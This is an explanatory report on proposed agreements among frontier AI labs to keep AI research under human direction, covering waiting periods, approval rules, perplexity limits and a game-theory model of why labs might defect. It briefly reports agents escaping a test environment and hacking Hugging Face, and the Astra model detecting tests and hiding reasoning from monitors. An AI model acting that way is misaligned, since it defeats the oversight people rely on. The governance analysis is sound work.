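# Industry agreements to keep AI research under human direction

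## Human-directed AI research and the problem of acting alone

An industry agreement to keep AI research under human direction would commit frontier labs to having people, rather than the models, keep deciding what to study and what to train next. Frontier labs are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Their models now do a growing share of the work of building the next ones. In September 2026 the heads of several labs publicly called for a slower pace, but a lab that slows down alone may only lose its place to a rival. Whether an agreement could solve that problem depends partly on what human direction means in practice and how much of it remains.

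### One research cycle

Automated AI R&D is research and development of AI models that AI systems carry out. In human-directed research, people choose the questions, judge the results and approve the next step, however much AI assists. A single project can be both.

Suppose a lab wants its next model to make fewer mistakes in long calculations. A researcher asks whether it would help to train on worked solutions that contain an error followed by its correction. Someone then writes code to generate such solutions and trains a small model on them. For days, someone watches for crashes and restarts failed jobs. When the scores arrive, someone must judge whether the small model calculates better or whether the test questions leaked into its training data. Finally, someone decides whether to use the method to train the next large model, a decision that commits a great deal of money and computing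 power.

Research can stay human-directed even when an AI system writes all the code and runs every job, as long as a person chooses the question and judges the answer. People have less control as AI takes over those remaining steps. If the system also proposes the question, a person can still reject it. If it also judges the results, the person who signs off is relying on a report from the system under review, and their approval may become a formality. Once the system decides what to train next without asking anyone, the lab has reached full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with no human involved. The broader term "recursive self-improvement" covers any case of AI systems improving their successors, including when people still direct the work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that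 this broader kind was starting to happen across the industry.

### How far automation has gone

Automation has gone furthest in carrying out work that someone else has specified. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports, using internal figures, that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also gives each new model the same task of making a small training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

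AI models lag in research judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions at which a researcher had gone down a wrong path, showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the suggestions with what the researcher did. It preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% in November 2025. This sample favours the models because the researcher had made a mistake in every case. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

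In September 2026 Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI R&D Claude performs. *AI's role in building AI surging?*, published by Mint, describes the scale behind the index, which was designed by the research nonprofit Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI "collaborates" under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. A task at AL4 can still count as human-directed research, provided that the supervisor evaluates the answer before accepting it.

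The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Yet over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

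Both companies chose their own measures, gathered the data and announced the results. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University warned in *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026) that public evidence on the subject depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Self-reports can also overstate gains. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that labour had sped up about 1.55 times in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

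METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, carried out a better check in November 2026. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the labs beyond access and usage credits. It spent about eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and found that the company's scores on an index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that the overall pace of progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic's staff still used the models mainly as assistants. METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important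 stages of training, CNA reported in *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and that the baseline years may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also had the right to redact, and the nonprofit disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show other developers how to go faster.

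Whether AI has doubled the pace of progress is also a policy question, because Anthropic made a doubling one of the capability thresholds in its safety framework, the published policy that ties such thresholds to required safeguards. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its technical report on the model Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, but that this assessment was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had determined the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026) argued in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

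METR leaned towards an earlier date, judging in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. The evidence therefore supports about a year of roughly doubled progress at one company, on well-specified tasks. It does not establish that the doubling will last or that it extends to other labs, which METR did not examine.

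### Why a lab might want people in charge, and why it might not

Today's models occasionally show misalignment, behaving in ways their developers did not intend. Anthropic warned in its June essay that such failures could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. A person who judges each result has a chance to catch a fault before it enters the next model.

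People may also lose their understanding of the research. OpenAI conceded that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, and that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. AI systems already do more work than people can review. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. One of the company's monitoring systems flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached a person. At that scale, people can direct only the main decisions.

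Amodei concludes that labs should deliberately slow capability gains, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive or attack anything and there was little to learn from them. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of study before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

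The opposing view is that AI-run research is the best hope of solving the safety problem in time. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. Anthropic provided some evidence for this in April 2026, when it had Claude-based agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, and their computing cost about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

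A crude ban on AI-run research might slow safety research the most. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, in a sample week in July 2026 safety took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, but 12% of the share used for research by AI itself. The disagreement is largely about whether people can check what the agents find. The April experiment had a numerical score with a known floor and ceiling. When a safety question has no such score, such as whether a model conceals its aims, someone has to weigh ambiguous evidence, and human-directed research reserves that step for people.

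### Restraint by one lab

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI models. Amodei cited the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin put it first among the causes of the shift in opinion.

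Even labs that agree the industry should slow down face a collective action problem, because all would gain if all held back, but each has reason not to hold back alone. If one lab's people approve every training decision and its research cycle takes three months, while a rival's automated cycle takes one, the rival would soon have the better models and the customers. A less cautious company would then build the system that worried the first lab. Anthropic wrote that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Martin likens the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by cheating whatever the other does.

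The labs' own conduct in 2026 fits this account. Amodei published his call to slow down on 12 September, during the weeks when METR was finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's unilateral commitment at that point was to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers with continuing, employee-like access to a lab's systems and staff. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for a voluntary slowdown over the same weekend that the company described its research speeding up.

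When a company restricts work on one model, computing power can also shift to its other models. After OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model on 7 August, the computing power used for one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. Training of other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

Acting alone may still influence other labs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which one lab's good practice spreads because recruits, customers and journalists ask other labs for it. He tells new hires to let the companies they turned down know which practice persuaded them, and he reports that those companies almost always take an interest. This evidence comes from his own experience. Also, how labs respond to a practice that attracts staff and requires little sacrifice is a poor guide to how they would respond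 to one that delays progress by months.

### Policy, pledge, agreement and law

Public debate often treats four different things as one "commitment". A waiting period is a fixed time after training during which a lab may not use a new model to build a more capable one. It could take any of these four forms.

| Form | What it means for a waiting period | Who can drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral policy | One lab sets a waiting period for itself | That lab, at any time |
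| Public pledge | A lab or its leaders promise in public to wait | Whoever made the promise, at some cost in reputation |
| Agreement between firms | Several labs promise one another to wait | No party, without breaking its word to the others |
| Law | A legislature requires every lab within its reach to wait | Only the legislature |

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would unilaterally wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, pointed out that he recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post. He said that Anthropic might lengthen the period over time. Because the policy is unilateral, Anthropic could also shorten it.

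Public statements are more common. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but made no promises about the conduct of its signatories' employers. Within a day of Amodei's September essay, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him, but their endorsements created no duty between the companies. Anthropic went a little further in June when it wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. This is a conditional pledge, a promise of restraint that takes effect only if named rivals do the same, although Anthropic named no rivals and said only what it expected to do.

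Firms that make an agreement must settle its terms, and Anthropic's list for a credible pause includes what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Amodei made coordination between labs in democratic countries the second step of his plan, but warned that some useful forms of it are legally challenging and would need government support. In November he outlined legislation with five principles, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Such a law would also bind labs that had refused every pledge and agreement, if they were within the legislature's jurisdiction.

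## What an agreement would have to require

An agreement among labs, like a statute, has to specify what the labs may not do. Scientists, companies and policy analysts have proposed five kinds of rules: requiring a person's approval before AI improves AI, making labs wait before they use a new model in research, capping how much research AI leads, requiring labs to pass a test before they build a more capable model, and limiting computing power. A lab could break any of these rules outright, or follow the wording while its people still lost control of the research.

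### Human approval of self-improvement

In March 2024, leading AI scientists met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI hosted the meeting, and the Turing award winners Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton attended, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The scientists proposed several "red lines" that AI should never cross. One of them, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, is that AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves, or create new systems of similar or greater ability, without "explicit human approval and assistance".

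Read literally, this rule covers what a system is able to do, so a lab could breach it by owning a model that could build its successor unaided, even if the lab never let it try. Amodei thinks models may soon have this ability. A lab could then comply only by technical means, for example by blocking the model's access to the computers that train new models until a person grants it. The scientists asked for human assistance as well as approval, so a signature alone would not be enough, but they did not define how much assistance a person must give.

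A person can easily give explicit approval for research without directing it. Suppose a research director signs a document authorising agents to improve the next model's long calculations. The agents then choose the questions, judge the results and put the best method into the next large training run. The research had explicit approval, and a person restarting a few failed jobs might even count as assistance, but no one directed it.

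A tighter rule would list the decisions that need separate approval, such as each change to the method for training a frontier model and the start of each large run. People could not approve every step, since tens of thousands of agents work at once on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. The rule would also have to give the approver the evidence, enough time to read it and the authority to refuse. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, says he wants people to control AI development "not just in name but in actual fact", and supports laws to enforce this worldwide. He also warns against policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, since the field has long worked this way. An approval rule can meet both concerns if it covers the listed decisions and exempts coding and routine experiments.

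IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* shifted the burden of proof to developers, asking them to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. A lab that went ahead without this proof would be in breach even if nothing had gone wrong. The difficulty is deciding what counts as proof, which is also a problem for the proposals for capability checkpoints.

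### A waiting period

Anthropic will keep any model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for the first 14 days after training, The Business Times reported. Amodei recommended a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for all frontier labs. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that Amodei likens it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one.

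A researcher who asked the new model on the ninth day to design an experiment for its successor would clearly breach the agreement. Other cases depend on how the rule is drafted. Labs first pretrain a model to predict a very large body of text, then use post-training to develop particular skills and behaviour. If the waiting period starts when training ends, a lab could use the half-finished model for research in the weeks before. If it starts when pretraining ends, much of it could pass during post-training. A lab could also release a series of small updates and claim that none of them advances the frontier, or have the new model write training examples for an older one and use the older one for the research. A careful rule would therefore start the waiting period when the model is finished, and would also cover unfinished versions and any model trained on the new one's output.

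Only Anthropic currently applies its 14-day rule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Amodei's essay doesn't provide for anyone to check the 14 days or log which jobs used the new model. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and argues that even a short delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

How much a wait slows a lab depends on how long the lab takes to get from one model to the next. If, for illustration, this takes 120 days and the wait adds fully to that time, a wait of w days stretches the cycle to 120 + w days. The lab then produces new models at 120 / (120 + w) of its former rate, which is about 90% for a wait of 14 days, 67% for 60 days and 57% for 90 days.

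The real effect would be smaller, because older models and people keep working during the wait. If they work at a fraction s of the speed that the newest model would allow, the cycle takes 120 + (1 − s)w days. The value of s is uncertain, but it can be roughly estimated from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled. If the doubling came in three equal steps, one for each new model, each step would raise the speed by about 26%, so the previous model would allow about 80% of the newest one's speed. The table shows the rate of new generations compared with no wait, using the same 120-day cycle.

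| Wait | Research stops during the wait | Research continues at half speed | Research continues at 80% speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 60 days | 67% | 80% | 91% |
| 90 days | 57% | 73% | 87% |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's 14 days would slow it by about 2%, and perhaps less if it would have spent those days testing the model anyway. Even 90 days would slow it by about 13%.

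The wait would slow research far more if AI-run research became very fast. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, say they cannot rule out jumps in capability as large as that of Claude Mythos arriving every week or even every day. Under a 60-day rule, at most six models a year could each help to build the next, even if training took no time. Under a 90-day rule the number would be four, and under a 14-day rule 26. If the cycle had shrunk to 10 days and the newest model did nearly all the research, a 60-day wait would cut the rate of progress to about 14% of what it would be without the wait. A waiting period therefore slows research little today and works mainly as a limit on a later, much faster process. This makes it easier for a lab to accept now, but labs would be under the most pressure to drop it when it began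 to matter.

### The exemption for safety research

Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety work from its 14 days. Some exemption is unavoidable, because people cannot study a new model without running it. There is also a serious argument for a broader exemption that lets the new model do safety research itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that he expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but doubts this work will advance fast enough to allow pretraining to speed up as much as it could. If he is right, safety research needs a head start, and an exemption gives it one. Fist and Khan similarly want any slowdown to move people and computing power into research that would make further automation safer.

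Much of the work that a lab could honestly label as safety research also makes models more capable. One example is the experiment in which Claude-based agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A lab needs such methods to oversee models that know more than their overseers, but it can also use them to train a stronger model on tasks that people cannot grade. Similarly, if a researcher finds that a model has been cheating on its training exercises and fixes the exercises, the next model learns the skill properly. Training on human feedback, which grew partly out of safety research, became a standard way to make chatbots useful.

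The exemption would also allow full automation of safety research, the part of AI research on which human control most depends. The newest model, which people understand least, could spend its first two weeks designing the tests and monitors used on it and its successors. Fist and Khan warn that a future model with unintended goals could undermine the safeguards planned for the next one.

Supporters can reply that people can check the agents' safety results and that unaided people may be too slow. This is persuasive where results can be scored reliably, but weaker where someone has to judge mixed evidence.

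A narrower exemption would let people run and test the new model during the wait, but leave the research itself to people and older models. If older models allow about 80% of the newest one's pace, safety research and capability research would both lose little by doing without the newest model for a few weeks. Both would lose more if each new model were a much better researcher than the last, so the broad exemption is most valuable to safety when it is also most dangerous. If labs keep the broad exemption, they could at least require a person to choose each exempt project and judge its result. Amodei has suggested that an evaluator could decide which work counts as safety research, which would be better than leaving the decision to a lab that gains from a generous definition.

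### A ceiling on what AI may lead

A lab could also accept a limit on how independently AI works, or on how much of the research it leads. An agreement based on Epoch AI's scale might forbid work at AL5 (full autonomy) and limit work at AL4, where AI leads, to 25% of research. Anthropic's 26% in August 2026 would have been just over that limit.

A limit on the AI's share of research addresses human direction more directly than a waiting period does, but the share is hard to measure. If the parties count tasks, a project that redesigns pretraining counts the same as one that tidies up charts. If they count computing power, an important idea that took a few minutes to produce counts for almost nothing. A lab near its limit could split one AI-led project into ten smaller ones and have a person type an instruction between them. The work might then qualify as AL3, close collaboration, even though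 nobody had put more thought into it. The lab could also give its staff many small tasks to bring down the AI's share.

In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a set of proposed requirements for frontier AI and listed metrics for recursive self-improvement among the tools that did not yet exist. Anthropic's index and METR's study have since provided first versions of these metrics, but each covers only one company, and labs had no reason to cheat on either.

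Fist and Khan propose, without giving a figure, to identify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, set thresholds for those and leave the rest alone. They argue that concrete thresholds could help people who disagree about the future to compromise. A lab that thinks full automation is decades away would see no loss in promising not to exceed a level it never expects to reach. They also cite a simple METR forecast in which AI could do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. If that came true, a fixed cap on the share of research done by AI would restrict a lab more every year, giving it a growing reason to reclassify its work.

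Such a rule could single out research on pretraining methods. In his essay, Pachocki says he thinks AI discoveries in this area would be the largest possible change, and that the usual concern with how many researchers AI replaces overlooks it. He considers an "avalanche" of such advances conceivable as soon as 2027. He attributes OpenAI's steep gains in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, but says that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. A rule that people must choose and judge all research on pretraining methods would cover far fewer projects than a cap on the whole research programme, but it would forbid the kind of AI contribution that labs expect to be most valuable.

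### Capability checkpoints and perplexity

Another approach places requirements on the resulting model instead of the research process. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general form. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay deployment or development. The parties need not agree on when the capability will arrive.

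On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed two principles for shared standards. The first is that there should be limits, which can change over time, on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The second is that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each successive capability threshold. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. In an accompanying post, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said that the details would matter a lot.

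Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage that was not in its training data and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To score it, one takes the logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, averages these over the passage and reverses the sign. The result is the log-perplexity, also known as cross-entropy loss:

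log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p(token) over all N tokens

Perplexity is e raised to this number, and lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki reported a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began to produce what he calls groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, and the models at 0.76 gave it 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

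Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to train models past it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Developers can follow the perplexity score during training, so a lab would know when it was nearing the limit. However, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that he proposed no figure for the first limit and no date.

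Pachocki himself lists several doubts about the measure. Labs test on different texts and train on different mixtures of data, so their scores are not directly comparable. The scores he published come from OpenAI's internal code, which other labs do not normally have. Labs also divide text into tokens differently. If one model splits a file into 250 tokens and scores 0.8, and another splits it into 200 tokens and scores 1.0, both have predicted the file equally well, because 250 × 0.8 and 200 × 1.0 both equal 200.

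Microsoft has shown that a comparison is possible under favourable conditions. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model, which uses the same tokens as OpenAI's models, on OpenAI's own text. It reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the access a special case and suggested scoring by bits per byte of text, which would allow comparisons between models that use different tokens. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, collects these responses.

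A more serious doubt is that perplexity doesn't reflect most progress made after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. As thezvi observed, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, though they were released almost three years apart. A lab could have stayed within a limit just beyond GPT-4's score for most of that time and still built much more capable models.

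The scale is also uncertain, because no model can predict text perfectly and nobody knows how low the score can go. Pachocki expects that, near the floor, smaller improvements will bring larger leaps in intelligence. Gregory Lewis argued more generally in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* that benchmarks can rank models but cannot measure the distance between them. A ranking is enough to tell whether a model has crossed a limit, but not to decide how far apart the limits in a series should be.

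A binding limit on perplexity would also give labs a reason to make their scores look worse, when they normally want them to look good. A lab could keep text resembling the test out of pretraining and add it later, or report the score of a weaker version of its model. Perplexity is therefore more trustworthy when OpenAI publishes it voluntarily than it would be as a legal limit. Even so, a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought perplexity a much better basis for a limit than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

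For the first threshold, OpenAI wants to require monitorability, roughly people's ability to see what a model is doing and why. For this, developers now rely heavily on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how this failed with OpenAI's Astra. The model recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Rodriguez says that the testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

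A lab could formally pass a monitorability test by showing that its monitors catch bad behaviour in staged cases that the model recognises as staged. Pachocki expects such tests to become less reliable as models improve, and mentions a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as a possible milestone. No successor has yet been agreed as a standard, so whoever defines it will largely decide how demanding the rule is.

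### Limits on computing power and training runs

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI suggested that leading developers could agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability. It also proposed that an international authority inspect projects above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power, and argued that tracking computing power and energy use could help make this workable.

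A limit on the computing power used for a training run is simple to state but also fairly simple to get around. If researchers find a way to train twice as efficiently, a lab can do within the same limit what used to take double the computing power. A lab can also do more post-training, let the finished model think for longer, or, if the limit applies only to single runs, move computing power to other models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a model's risks increasingly depend on the software around it and on the computing power used to run it, so thresholds based on training may quickly go out of date. They would have the law cover large developers instead of particular models. An agreement between named companies would do this automatically, but it would still have to specify what those companies may not do.

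An agreement could regulate how labs conduct training runs without limiting the size of the runs. Anthropic says that it assesses the risks before more powerful runs and requires its Responsible Scaling Officer to sign off the assessment. It also says that it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date, so nobody can confirm the delay. Any rule requiring labs to start later would have this weakness, because a lab can choose the date from which the delay is measured. A rule requiring labs to pause a run at fixed points, such as each time its use of computing power doubles, would be easier to check. The rule could also require a person to review the unfinished model and decide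 whether to authorise the next stage.

### Which rules keep people in charge

A useful test of an agreement is whether a lab could comply with it while AI did all of the lab's research. The lab could easily keep to a 90-day wait, since its AI could sit idle for part of the year or work on exempt projects. It could also stay under a limit on computing power. Pachocki says an advantage of perplexity is that the measure works at any degree of automation, and for the same reason a perplexity limit would permit full automation below the limit. These rules give people time, but they leave it to the lab whether people use that time to keep control.

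Only the approval requirement and the ceiling on autonomy rule out such a lab, and only if the drafters specify which decisions people must make. A checkpoint could help if passing it required evidence that people understand the model, rather than a score on a test that AI had designed.

An outsider could check compliance with the time-buying rules by inspecting records of dates, computing power and scores. It is much harder to establish whether a person really judged a result, and an approval rule also needs time to work. METR's study of Anthropic took about eleven weeks. Although it measured the pace of research rather than vetting one model, it is a reasonable indication of how long a serious outside review takes. That would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one. The most promising combination is therefore a wait of two to three months that ends only when a named person has reviewed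 the new model and decided what research it may do.

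## Why a lab would break the agreement

Suppose two frontier labs agree not to let a new model work on its successor until a named person has reviewed it. Both want the agreement to last, but each knows it would gain ground before anyone noticed if it quietly put its new model to work in the first week. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to work out when this temptation is too strong for the agreement to last.

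### The temptation and the threat

In each period of, say, three months, each of two labs either keeps the agreement or breaks it. The outcome is worth C to a lab's managers if both labs keep it, D if their lab cheats alone, and P if both race openly. These values cover everything the managers care about, which may include safety as well as profit. The managers most prefer to cheat alone, then for both labs to keep the agreement, then for both to race (D > C > P). The worst outcome for them is to keep the agreement while the other lab cheats.

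If the labs faced this choice only once, each would cheat. But they face it every quarter, so a lab that cheats must expect the other to start racing once it finds out. Two quantities determine how much this threat matters. The discount factor, d, is the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. It lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more patient lab. The detection lag, k, is the number of periods before the other lab discovers the breach. We assume that both labs race forever after that.

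A lab that keeps the agreement earns C in every period. The total, in today's value, is:

C + Cd + Cd² + … = C / (1 − d)

A lab that cheats earns D for k periods and P in every period after that:

D(1 − d^k) / (1 − d) + P d^k / (1 − d)

Keeping the agreement pays if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives C ≥ D − d^k (D − P), which rearranges to:

d^k ≥ (D − C) / (D − P)

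On the right, D − C is what a lab gains in each period of undetected cheating, and D − P is what it loses in each period once cheating gives way to open racing. On the left, d^k is the weight the lab gives to everything after discovery. A longer lag makes this weight smaller.

If C = 10, D = 18 and P = 6, the right-hand side is 8/12, or 0.667. If the other lab finds out after one quarter, d must be at least 0.667. If it takes two quarters, d must be at least 0.816, the square root of 0.667, and if it takes three, at least 0.874. A lab with a d of 0.95 would therefore keep the agreement even if cheating stayed secret for seven quarters.

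The race could also end for good, perhaps because one lab gains an unbeatable lead, a government takes over or a disaster closes the industry. If the chance of this is 10% in each period, the lab's effective d falls from 0.95 to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, because the lab receives later payoffs only if the race is still going. The agreement then holds with a lag of two periods, where d^k is 0.731, but fails with a lag of three, where d^k is 0.625.

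| Detection lag | Lowest d that sustains the agreement | Lab with d = 0.95 | Same lab, 10% chance per period that the race ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.667 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| 2 periods | 0.816 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| 3 periods | 0.874 | Keeps it | Breaks it |
| 8 periods | 0.951 | Breaks it | Breaks it |

Much of a lab's incentive to break the agreement thus comes from expecting the race to end soon. A 10% chance per quarter that the race ends amounts to about 34% a year, which is high but not absurd for people who think that AI may soon design its own successors. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made a related point in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI. If AI progresses very fast, developers may face something closer to a single choice than a repeated one, which gives them less reason to cooperate.

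For simplicity, the calculation assumes two identical labs whose payoffs stay the same from one period to the next. It also assumes that every breach is detected after exactly k periods, that there are no false alarms, and that neither lab ever forgives a breach. The last assumption is doubtful, because open racing also hurts the cheated lab, and both would gain by returning to the agreement. A milder punishment can work if the labs are patient. With d = 0.95 and a lag of two periods, five quarters of racing before a return to the agreement are enough to make cheating unprofitable. With d = 0.855, it takes nine quarters.

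The labs may also fail to cooperate even when the condition is met. If each expects the other to race, racing is the best response for both, however patient they are.

### When cheating helps a lab win

The most important assumption is that cheating does not raise a lab's chance of winning. In the example, the 10% chance in each period that the race ends wipes out later payoffs without favouring either lab. Suppose instead that whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize worth 200, and that cheating raises a lab's odds of winning from 50% to 70% while it lasts. Cheating is then worth an extra 10% × 20% × 200 = 4 in each period, and the threshold becomes 12/16, or 0.75. With the effective d of 0.855, the agreement now survives only if the other lab finds out within one period.

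Even this assumes that the odds become even again once the cheating is discovered. If the cheat keeps its 70% odds, open racing is worth 6 + 4 = 10 to it, on top of the even share of the prize that it could expect anyway. Restraint was also worth 10, so the cheat loses nothing by being caught, and the threat of racing cannot deter it, however quickly the other lab finds out.

The value of a head start is uncertain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. The race runs from AI that can automate software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan measures risk by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe. If one rule bound all three labs, they would do best to accept another month of delay whenever it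 lowered this total by at least 0.25 percentage points. A lab deciding for itself would require a reduction of about 8.3 points. The difference arises mostly because arriving earlier improves the lab's odds of the prize (7.5 points), and partly because the lab counts only its own share of the hazard it causes (0.5 points). The labs finish in 18 months when they race and in 69 under the common rule. If they merely pledged to keep to the slower pace, each would gain by speeding up.

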